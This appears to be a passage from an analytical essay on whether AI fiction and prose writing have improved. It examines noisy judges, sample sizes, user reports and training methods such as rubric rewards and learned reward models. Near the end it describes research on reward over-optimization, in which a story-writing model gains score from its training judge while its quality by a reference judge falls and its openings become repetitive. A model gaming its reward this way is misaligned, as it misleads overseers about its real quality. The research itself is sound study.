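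A few novels with substantial AI text earn far more than the average for such books. The highest-earning one took in $643,000 from 80,431 sales within a year of its release. Some AI-assisted fiction can therefore find a wide readership, at least when readers don't know how the author produced it. But a human may have written nearly three-quarters of a book in this group, and we can't tell from its sales who thought of the plot.

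Stigma can undo a book's commercial success without any change in the text. In 2026 the publisher Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. If Amazon began labeling AI books, their sales might fall overnight, which would look like a decline in quality to anyone using sales to track progress. Low prices can instead raise sales. AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's main sample cost about $8 on average and human books about $16.50, so a reader may have bought the cheaper book while expecting to enjoy it less.

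The novels that sell best also differ from the ones literary judges admire. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each novel consisted of rare phrases that already existed in a handful of other books, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture." These phrases made up 19.1% of the text in award-winning fiction, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers without AI text and 41.6% in bestsellers with substantial AI text. Among the AI bestsellers, books that earned more tended to contain more of these phrases. Revenue could therefore rise as prose becomes less original, though the correlation doesn't prove that familiar language sells books.

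Buyers also pay before they read most of a book, so a sale shows only that the description and opening pages were appealing. Someone who gives up in the third chapter still counts as a customer. A fiction site that ranked models by engagement could measure whether people kept reading. But if 60% of a model's 50 readers continued to the next chapter, the margin of error would be about 14 points, too large to separate most models. A cliffhanger might also keep people reading a story they would later say they hadn't enjoyed.

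## How weak measurement can hide or distort progress

Progress can stay hidden when samples are small, such as a fiction site's 50 readers per model, when judges make mistakes or experts disagree, and when prompts are too easy or rating scales shift. Simple formulas give the rough size of these effects and help show whether they could make rapid progress in writing look slow.

### Judges that are sometimes wrong

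A judge's random mistakes pull measured win rates toward 50%. If a model's true win rate is p and the judge identifies the better story with probability a, the model gets credit when it wins and the judge is right, and also when it loses and the judge is wrong:

measured win rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Fein and colleagues' best off-the-shelf judge agreed with Reddit's upvotes 73% of the time. If a judge picked the better response at that rate, a model with a true win rate of 80% would appear to win about 64% of comparisons. On Arena's scale, this would shrink the model's lead from 241 points to 98.

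This kind of error can also make steady progress seem to slow down. In the table, each generation is 100 points better than the last, and the same judge compares each one with a single old model.

| True lead over the old model | True win rate | Measured win rate | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 56% | 45 points |
| 200 points | 76% | 62% | 85 points |
| 300 points | 85% | 66% | 116 points |
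| 400 points | 91% | 69% | 138 points |

The measured gain per generation falls from 45 points to 22, because even a model that won every pair would score only 73%. Comparing each model with the one before it would shrink every step to 45 points but wouldn't create a false slowdown.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a more general version in which the error rate can depend on which model wrote the better story. The calculation also treats the judge's agreement with upvotes as its accuracy. On machine-written stories the same judge did no better than chance, and at a = 0.5 every true win rate appears as 50%.

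A researcher who knows a can reverse the formula:

true win rate = (measured win rate − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

The estimated true win rate depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, a. A measured win rate of 64% implies a true rate of about 73% if the judge is right 80% of the time, but about 96% if it is right 65% of the time. Correcting for the judge's errors also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of about 2 at a = 0.73 and more than 12 at a = 0.54.

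### What 71% agreement means

Human experts make mistakes too. If two experts each match a consensus verdict with probability q, independently of each other, they agree when both match it or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each picked the better output about 82% of the time. A true win rate of 80% would then appear as 69% with one expert per comparison, or 75% with a majority vote of three.

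Because Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie against a win as half an agreement, q may be somewhat higher. If ties occurred at random and made up about 3% of verdicts, as in GPT-5's comparisons, q would be about 0.83. If they made up a fifth of verdicts, q would be about 0.88.

A bigger problem is that agreement also depends on how one-sided the contest is. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons with human work. Two graders who picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time, without opening the files, would agree on 78% of those comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement for the weakest models. Agreement can therefore fall as models catch up with professionals, even if the graders are as careful as before.

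GPT-4o's score also shows that the graders' error rate, q, can't be constant. If graders missed the consensus 18% of the time on every comparison, no model could score much below 18%. They must make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly worse, and more when the two are close in quality. Their errors would then shrink the measured gap between two good models more than the gap between a good model and a bad one.

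Human errors also affect the judge's 73% agreement rate. If the human verdicts matched a consensus 82% of the time and the judge's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, 73% agreement would mean the judge was right about 86% of the time. Correcting a win rate with a = 0.73 would then overstate the improvement.

The same 71% agreement could come from differences in taste. If 82% of experts always preferred one story and 18% always preferred the other, two experts chosen at random would agree just as often. The measured win rate would then be the true share of experts who preferred the story, and it would not understate the improvement.

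### Prompts that leave little room for improvement

Voters can reward a better model only where its answers are noticeably better. Suppose two models handle the easiest 70% of requests equally well, so voters split evenly on those, while the newer model wins 90% of comparisons on the remaining hard requests. Its overall win rate is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 62%. On the Elo scale, a 382-point gap on the hard requests shrinks to 85 points overall. If the share of easy requests grew to 85%, the overall win rate would drop to 56%, even if the newer model still won 90% of comparisons on hard requests.

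LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* shows how much the choice of prompts can affect a comparison between models. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On the hardest prompts from expert users, Opus 4.5 scored 1,545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,440. These scores imply that Opus would win 49% of its comparisons with Grok on general prompts and 65% on the hardest expert prompts.

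Hard prompts also separated OpenAI's generations more clearly. The GPT-5 series and OpenAI's later reasoning models scored 14 to 35 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the GPT-4 family scored 13 to 39 points lower, so the gap between a GPT-5 model and a GPT-4 model was at least 27 points wider on expert prompts. But harder prompts don't always favor newer models, since Grok 4.1 lost 25 points on them and the older Grok 4 gained 22. Experts may also ask about different subjects, so some of these differences could come from subject matter instead of difficulty.

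A harder writing prompt usually requires a longer or more constrained piece. The choice of readers also limits how much progress an evaluation can detect, because lay readers can miss improvements that experts notice.

### Scales that move

If a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool, it can change even when the model's stories don't. Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of Lech Mazur's benchmark for this reason. Changes in how people vote can also shift ratings when the stories stay the same.

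A new voting rule can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. In May 2026, Arena began counting battles drawn from ordinary chats. It discards those the user skips, so only votes for one answer or the other count. Suppose voters used to prefer the better of two models in 45% of battles, call a tie in 25% and prefer the other model in 30%. With ties counted as half-wins, the better model scores 57.5%, a lead of 53 rating points. If everyone who would have called a tie now skips, it wins 60% of the remaining votes and leads by 70 points. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly, and these battles supply only some of its votes.

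Arena also found that its steerability score for AI agents failed to credit newer models for needing fewer corrections. The score recorded how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. If an old model makes 20 mistakes and fixes 16, while a new one makes 5 and fixes 4, both score 80%. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable unless Arena recalculates the old ones, as it plans to do.

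### Pass or fail

A test that counts only complete success hides partial progress. In 2026, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that reproduced a published experiment. In that experiment, two programs argue over which digit an image shows, taking turns to reveal pixels to a judge. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher checked each attempt against 14 requirements.

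The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost no attempt succeeded completely until GPT-5. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but failed on subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. Counting only complete successes made the ability seem to appear all at once.

The arithmetic explains the sudden jump. If a model meets each requirement with probability r, independently of the others, then

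chance of complete success = r¹⁴

A pass mark that requires complete success hides early progress and exaggerates later progress. Raising r from 50% to 80% increases the chance of complete success from almost nothing to 4%, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases that chance to 49%.

One coding task with three attempts per model can't show how common this pattern is, and fiction has no agreed list of requirements. Still, *Art or Artifice?* contains a similar case. GPT-4's stories passed more of the 14 tests than GPT-3.5's, but experts nearly always ranked the *New Yorker* story first. Asking only whether a model could match *The New Yorker* would have hidden most of the difference between the two models. People who ask whether a chatbot's story is good enough to publish may miss progress in the same way.

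### How many comparisons a small improvement needs

A new model that wins 55% of comparisons with its predecessor has improved, but a study needs many comparisons to detect this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out what such a calculation requires: the smallest difference worth detecting, the accepted rate of false alarms and the chance of finding a real difference. With the usual choices, 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the number of comparisons is about

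n = 1.96 ÷ (measured win rate − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons with a perfect judge | With a judge that is right 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 230 |
| 60% | 200 | 930 |
| 55% | 780 | 3,700 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 23,000 |

The comparisons must be independent, so 780 votes on 20 prompts are not enough. If 40 people vote on the same two stories, their votes mostly show how those two stories compare, and the other model might win on the next prompt.

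Many studies are much smaller. *SFT-TA* (2025) calculated that with 100 pairs, a system's win rate must be about 70% for a study to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that human evaluations of text summaries typically used 50 to 100 items. For two systems of similar quality, 100 items gave only about a 20% chance of finding the difference, and 500 gave about 50%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 human-evaluation experiments from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 24% included significance tests and only one calculated the necessary sample size in advance.

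With 100 comparisons, a study would detect a true 55% win rate only about one time in six. To be detected, the improvement would have to show up as a measured win rate of about 60% or more, which would overstate it. Small studies of the same modest trend can therefore find no progress in some cases and exaggerated progress in others.

Detecting progress takes far fewer comparisons when the models are several generations apart. If each of five new models beats its predecessor 55% of the time, the improvements add up to about 174 Elo points, and the newest model should beat the original about 73% of the time. A perfect judge could detect that difference in fewer than 40 comparisons.

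### Whether error could explain slow progress

Random error makes an improvement look smaller, but it doesn't make it look like a decline. Schultzberg (2026) derives this result in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for judges that mark each answer as good or bad, do better than chance, and are equally accurate for both versions being compared.

Large improvements can be detected even when measurements contain a lot of error. GDPval's experts often disagreed, yet they recorded a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Suppose that writing had improved as much as office work did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, from a 37% win rate to 60%. A judge that was right 73% of the time would have shown a rise from 44% to 55%, which a few hundred comparisons per model could detect. Only a judge close to chance would miss it, such as one with 54% accuracy, which would show a rise of about two percentage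 points.

Noise can also make two measures of quality look less closely related than they are. In Schultzberg's worked example, changes in an automatic score explain 60% of the variation in changes in users' behavior, but appear to explain only 24% because both measurements are noisy. A weak correlation between a creativity test and editors' ratings might therefore understate how closely the qualities they measure are related.

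But in Schultzberg's real data, noise can't explain the weak relationship between the judge's ratings and clicks. He used 183 headline experiments from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both the ratings and the clicks were measured fairly precisely, and even after a correction for noise, differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. A larger sample or a more consistent judge wouldn't have fixed this, because the judge was rating clarity and readers evidently clicked for other reasons.

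Systematic bias is more dangerous than random error because it can reverse a result. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a judge approves 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The old version of a product gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. If the judge approves only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because of their style, the 2-point improvement appears as a 0.25-point decline.

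The same bias can create false progress. If both versions gave good answers 63% of the time, and the judge approved 93% of the new version's good answers instead of 90%, the new version would appear almost 2 percentage points better. Warmth could have a similar effect on Arena's voters.

Unequal errors occur in real evaluations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and found that GPT-4o-mini overestimated Claude 4 Opus's win rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the margins of error around GPT-4o-mini's uncorrected results never included the true win rate. The margins around GPT-5.2's results almost always did, but only because its errors happened to cancel out.

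*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that some apparent advances may come from such biases and recommends correcting for them. The correction can go wrong if researchers estimate a judge's accuracy on one model and apply it to another. Fiedler tested this with multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. One judge was barely better than guessing at marking Gemma 3's biology answers, but much better at marking Qwen 2.5's. In biology, a correction based on one model's answers could make the worse model look clearly better. A writing benchmark would therefore need human verdicts on stories from each generation of models, and those verdicts would also contain errors because there is no answer key.

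### Judging every generation at once

School examiners have a similar problem when they ask whether standards have changed over decades. In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues used 66 archived English exam scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012. They retyped the questions and had one researcher copy out every answer by hand, so that the typeface and handwriting wouldn't reveal a script's age. Twenty mathematics PhD students then made 5,000 pairwise comparisons within two weeks, each time choosing the script they thought was by the better mathematician. None of them guessed that the study was about standards over time.

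A Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into a scale with a reliability of 0.80. On that scale, a grade B from 1996 or 2012 was roughly equal to a grade E from the 1960s, but the study found no evidence of a decline after 1996. Hiding a script's age takes time but seems worthwhile. *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts* (Jones, Foster and Hunter, 2022) later found that exam papers needed to be put into a consistent format.

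The same design would work for AI writing. Researchers would collect stories, letters and advice from every model generation in response to the same prompts, including long and difficult ones. Downloadable models can still write new responses, but the researchers would need saved responses from withdrawn models such as GPT-4.5. They would put all the texts in the same format, and the same experts would compare them in a single round, without knowing that the study was about progress.

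Five model generations make ten pairs, so comparing every pair on 100 story prompts would require 1,000 comparisons of two stories each. At Chakrabarty and colleagues' estimate of half an hour and $20 per story, they would take about 1,000 hours of reading and cost about $40,000. The 100 comparisons between the oldest and newest models would be enough to detect a win rate of about 64%, if the experts made no mistakes.

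The experts should also compare some finished human stories with early drafts of the same stories, and judge some pairs twice. If they consistently preferred the finished stories but split evenly between stories by 2023 and 2026 models, that would be good evidence of stagnation on those prompts. If they couldn't distinguish the drafts from the finished stories either, the even split would show only that the test was too weak.

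Experts, Arena-style voters and LLM judges should compare the same pairs of outputs from older and newer models. If the experts strongly preferred the newer models and the other judges barely did, weak measurement would have hidden the progress. Asking the experts to also mark specific faults would reveal partial improvements that an overall choice misses.

Even with an archive, experts in 2026 would judge old prose by today's taste, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge about their mathematicians, and they may be tired of phrases that seemed fresh in 2023. The stories would reflect each model's default style as well as its ability. To separate the two, the researchers could collect a second set of stories, using the best prompt they can find for each model that still runs.

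## The case that progress in writing has really been slow

Without a blind comparison of prose from several model generations, the case that writing has lagged depends on reports from people who use the models closely and on an argument about how developers train them.

### What close users report

When Nathan Lambert began his textbook on post-training in 2024, he half expected to look foolish for publishing it in 2026. In August 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that he had been wrong. Models could write a good explanatory sentence, but whole chapters had confusing wording and random conceptual errors. They did much better at small, well-defined jobs, such as when GPT-5.5 Pro found tiny typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages and Claude suggested ways past writer's block. Lambert estimates that AI saves an author only 10% to 20% of the effort.

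He knows the subject well enough to notice errors that most readers would miss, and he worked with successive models on one long project. But he relied on his memory of years of use and did not compare old and new chapters side by side, and his standards may have risen as the models improved. He also says that the models have become a bit better as writing assistants, so he is not claiming that there was no progress. His main complaint is that writing improved slowly while coding and mathematics went from "okay to superhuman."

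Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that at a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, explaining that OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. A chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product, and Arena's voters also rank GPT-5.2's writing below GPT-4.5's. But he was describing neglect at one company, which doesn't show that writing is hard to improve.

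For *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data labelers to find out why models write badly. She concludes that good writing is hard to evaluate, that it requires real-life experience, and that other training goals get in its way because it isn't a business priority. She also recalls Altman guessing that even GPT-7 might only manage the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem." Her interviews help explain why progress in writing might lag, but she didn't measure whether it does.

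The startup investor Y Combinator goes further in its *Requests for Startups*, claiming that models have become worse at writing since 2024 and 2025, and that the training rewards that make them good at code flatten their style. It offers no data, and it has a reason to describe the problem as large because it wants founders to work on it. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, pairs this claim with one measured change. When four ChatGPT models answered the same 1,500 prompts, the newer ones used "I'd" much more often. This shows that style changes between versions, but not whether the writing got worse.

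### The models of autumn 2026

Opinions of the newest models are mixed, even among the same testers. The staff of Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, wrote in *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* that GPT-6 Astra had produced writing they wanted to keep. In late November they called its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, "a real step back for writing." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that verdict in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but he also quotes a programmer who found the same model much better than Claude at writing clearly. Both could be right, since a model can explain code well and still write dull essays.

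The companies' statements also suggest that writing doesn't simply follow general ability. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* directs developers to Astra for the hardest reasoning and coding, but to the faster GPT-6.1 Terra for "clear, natural writing." Anthropic says testers found that Claude Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But Anthropic sells the model, and clarity is only part of good writing.

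Some people see more progress than Lambert does. Coral Hart, who has produced nearly 400 romance novels with chatbots since February 2025, says in Wilkins (2026), *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, that recent models have changed how she works. "I can now draft the whole book in one sequence," she says. Hart makes her living from these books, and a romance novel can follow a familiar plot in a way that a textbook chapter can't. Still, a model that can draft a coherent book has improved in a way that a test on 500-word stories would miss.

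Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* describes a blind test at Villanova University in which readers rated an AI story as better and more absorbing than a human one. The test used only two stories, so it shows little about AI fiction in general and nothing about whether it is improving.

Evidence from literary prizes is hard to interpret. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that Pangram's detector classified several recent prize-winning stories as AI-generated, and argues that the judges lacked taste. If the detector is right, the wins could instead mean that AI prose has become good enough to earn prizes. One winning author's agency maintains that he wrote his story himself, and a detector's result can't settle whether he did.

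### The argument from training

The way models are trained might make writing lag even at a company that cared about it. RLVR needs an automatic check, which stories don't have, so any improvement in fiction has to come from something other than RLVR.

Karpathy names two such routes: generalization, in which a skill the model practiced on checkable tasks carries over to others, and imitation of good examples, which he considers a weaker method. A developer can also train a reward model to grade work that has no answer key. The conclusion that writing will lag follows only if all three methods work less well than training with an answer key.

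The least certain part is how much progress on checkable tasks carries over to writing. Lambert thinks writing well is nearly unrelated to most of the skills that have improved, while Y Combinator believes that training on code makes writing worse. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage raised one preference score and lowered another. The evidence from GPT-5.2 is also inconclusive, because OpenAI both trained it heavily on technical tasks and paid less attention to its prose.

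A developer could test whether technical training harms writing by taking two copies of one pretrained model and putting only one through RLVR on mathematics and code. Both would then receive the same training in writing, and experts would compare their stories without knowing which copy wrote which. If the copy trained with RLVR wrote worse, that would be evidence for Y Combinator's claim. If the two wrote equally well, neglect of writing would explain GPT-5.2's prose better than damage from technical training.

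On this argument, writing should still improve slowly even if little carries over, because larger models and better examples can help. Lambert notes that two of the models best known for their writing, GPT-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, are fairly old, and he describes GPT-4.5 as big. If GPT-4.5 wrote well because of its size, writing would have lost a source of improvement when companies moved their effort from larger models to RLVR.

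### When the measure is also the reward

Slow progress and weak measurement are compatible explanations, because weak measurement can cause slow progress. Developers use similar judges to measure writing and to train models to write, so training doesn't reward improvements that the judges can't detect.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two stories with probability a, and its mistakes are random. Training then pushes the model toward better writing a share a of the time and toward worse writing the rest of the time:

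average push = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

The push is 1 with a perfect judge, 0.46 with a judge that is right 73% of the time, and 0.08 with one that is right 54% of the time. The judge's mistakes also add noise, so the number of comparisons needed for an equally clear signal grows roughly as 1 ÷ (2a − 1)², where a is the judge's accuracy. That is about 5 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge at 73% accuracy, and about 160 times as many at 54%.

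A developer can overcome a judge's random mistakes by paying for more comparisons, but more comparisons make consistent mistakes worse. If the judge always favors grand closing lines, further training will produce more of them.

Weak judges also slow research by making it hard to tell whether a new training method improved a model's stories. Detecting a small improvement with an unreliable judge can take thousands of comparisons, so a team that runs a few hundred will often discard a method that works. Weak measurement can therefore slow progress itself, and better judges would speed it up as well as reveal more of it.

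### Rubrics as rewards

One way to replace the missing check is to have an LLM judge mark which criteria in a rubric each story meets, then use the score as the reward. *Rewarding Creativity* cites work by Gunjal and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues that takes this approach. The rubric breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones, some of which a judge can answer reliably, such as whether a character who died in the second scene reappears in the fourth.

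Sun thinks the difficulty of evaluating writing may be the easiest cause of slow progress to overcome, because companies could hire better experts to write the rubrics. One evaluator she spoke to had been told to measure tone by counting exclamation marks and to grade fan fiction on its "factuality."

But her main evidence is weaker than she suggests. She says the 14 tests in *Art or Artifice?* produced high agreement among both experts and LLM judges, but the experts agreed only moderately, and the models' answers were unrelated to the experts'. LLM judges have improved since 2023, yet *CreativityPrism* still found only five of the 14 tests reliable enough to automate.

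A rubric can also stop measuring quality once a model trains on it. Before training, a story with subtext probably has other virtues, because writing subtext takes skill. A model that earns points for subtext could learn to put a stock symbol, such as a cracked mirror, in every story. The judge would still mark the criterion as met, but meeting it would no longer indicate skill.

### A reward model that learned from screenwriters

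*Rewarding Creativity* describes a more direct attempt by researchers at Alibaba. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same pairs and wrote out its reasons. The researchers kept about 1,400 cases in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of the order of the continuations, and trained a smaller model to reproduce that reasoning.

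They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several leading models agreed. The judge received +1 for choosing the preferred continuation and −1 for choosing the other, with extra weight on confident mistakes. This in effect made judging a checkable task, with the screenwriters' choices and the models' shared verdicts treated as the correct answers.

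On 500 further pairs, the finished judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size. The researchers then used the judge to train a story-writing model, which had already been trained on a large collection of fiction and about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. For each prompt, the model wrote several continuations. The software picked one at random as a reference and rewarded each of the others according to whether the judge preferred it to the reference.

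People compared the resulting stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Opponent of the trained writer | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate (tie = half a win) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 77% |
| Same model trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | 67% |

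The top row is the most important because it shows that reinforcement learning can improve fiction, as judged by human readers, without an automatic check. In another comparison, the models differed only in their reward model, and the one with the better reward model won 62.7% of the time. A better measure of stories therefore produced better stories, which supports the idea that weak measures have held back progress in writing.

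The win over Gemini is less impressive than it looks. Alibaba had trained its writing model on fiction and on exactly this kind of task, continuing a story from character profiles and an outline, while Gemini is a general-purpose model. The continuations were also short. Lambert's complaint was about organizing a chapter, and here the outline already provided part of that organization.

### Training past the point of improvement

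A learned judge becomes less reliable as training goes on. In *reward over-optimization*, a model's score from the judge that trains it keeps rising while its quality, by another standard, falls. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports this in creative writing.

The researchers first trained a large reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from *LitBench*. It chose the story with more upvotes in 79% of the pairs held back from training. They then trained smaller judges to copy its verdicts, and used each one to train a story writer by having the judge repeatedly choose between two of the writer's stories. Every ten steps they saved samples of the writer's work, which both the small judge and the reference judge compared with earlier samples.

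In one run, the small judge agreed with the reference judge on about 83% of test pairs. The two then came apart:

| | Step 320 | Step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the judge that trained the writer | 1,808 | 1,972 |
| Rating by the reference judge | 803 | 502 |

Only changes within each row are meaningful. The training judge would prefer the later stories about 72% of the time, whereas the reference judge would prefer the earlier ones about 85% of the time. The exact size of the fall in the reference rating is uncertain, because step 320 was the writer's peak and the rating was still 577 at step 450. But anyone who watched only the training judge's score would have thought the writer was still improving.

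The small judge was trained on stories written by people, and the writer's stories may have become steadily less like those. If so, the judge's accuracy on the original pairs would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Raychev and colleagues consider this possible but didn't test it.

Their other results also suggest that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a writer. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly trained the higher-rated writer in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. One reasoning judge trained a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Making the judge larger helped more reliably. For one writer, replacing a 4-billion-parameter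 direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the reference rating by 163 points.

The writer could also get high ratings despite extreme repetition. In one setting, 94% of the stories from its highest-rated stage had the same opening line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot penalize this.

No people read the stories, so the reference judge's falling ratings don't prove that readers would have liked them less. All the models came from one family, Qwen3, and each setting had only one training run. A different Qwen model chose the story from the writer with a direct judge in 42 of 80 pairs, which is no clear preference. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their main ranking depends on which reference judge they chose.

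Alibaba's results show that learned rewards can improve stories, but the scaling study shows why developers have to stop the training early or keep collecting human judgments of the model's latest writing. DeepSeek used its preference-based reward only late in training for a similar reason. Training in mathematics needs far less of this supervision, so the same budget improves a model's prose less than its mathematics.

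### Replies and what they predict

Literary judges came to prefer GPT-4o's imitations of famous authors after fine-tuning, which suggests that progress may have been slow mostly because of models' default habits. If so, a company could release a much better writer at any time without a more capable model. Every's reversal on Astra shows that opinion can worsen just as abruptly.

But models' underlying writing ability may have stopped growing. To test this, researchers could fine-tune downloadable models from 2024 and 2026 on the same novels and have experts compare the results. If underlying ability has improved, the experts should clearly prefer the newer model's writing, even if the two models' default prose is about equally good.

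Lambert suggests that people rarely ask for a model's best work. He asked Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, and it answered quickly. When he asked how it had worked, its reply described a minimal plan and a poem written straight through. A model's account of its own process is weak evidence, but most users probably do ask for one quick draft. On this view, the next models should write much better when they have time to draft, criticize and revise, even if their quick answers barely change.

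Revision still requires judgment, however, because the model has to identify the better draft. Fein and colleagues' best reward model had only modest success at picking the stories that readers preferred. Producing more drafts will help little until models get better at choosing between them.

Planning and revision look more promising for long non-fiction. Lambert compares models' trouble with chapters to the compounding errors that RLVR has greatly reduced in mathematics and code. Suppose a chapter has 30 passages and each has a 3% chance of confusing the argument. The chance that none of them does is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. If the model rereads the chapter and fixes half of those faults, the chance rises to about 64%. Many such faults are at least partly checkable, including contradictions, undefined terms and repeated explanations.

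The next models should therefore improve more on whole chapters than on single pages, particularly when they can work for hours and reread everything. Lambert expects AI to master long non-fiction before creative writing, but doubts that better prompts and tools will multiply what models can do. He predicts that in two to five years, people will still do much of the work on the best textbooks. If models that revise at length remove the contradictions but still write muddled chapters, he will have been right that organizing knowledge is the hard part.

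If the cause is instead neglect, writing should improve soon after a company decides to work on it. In January Altman hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. After the release of GPT-6.2 in November, he said OpenAI would prioritize making its models nicer to work with. If OpenAI follows through and experts notice a clear improvement, neglect was a large part of the problem. The difficulty of judging prose is the better explanation if experts notice no clear improvement despite heavy spending.

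If Sun is right about experience, lacking it would limit models more in some kinds of writing than in others. A model can learn about grief from novels, but it can't know what happened at last night's council meeting unless someone tells it. If models mainly lack information, a model given a reporter's notes and recordings should write nearly as good an article as the reporter. If the article is accurate but lifeless, and the next model's article is too, experience must contribute something that the notes and recordings don't capture.
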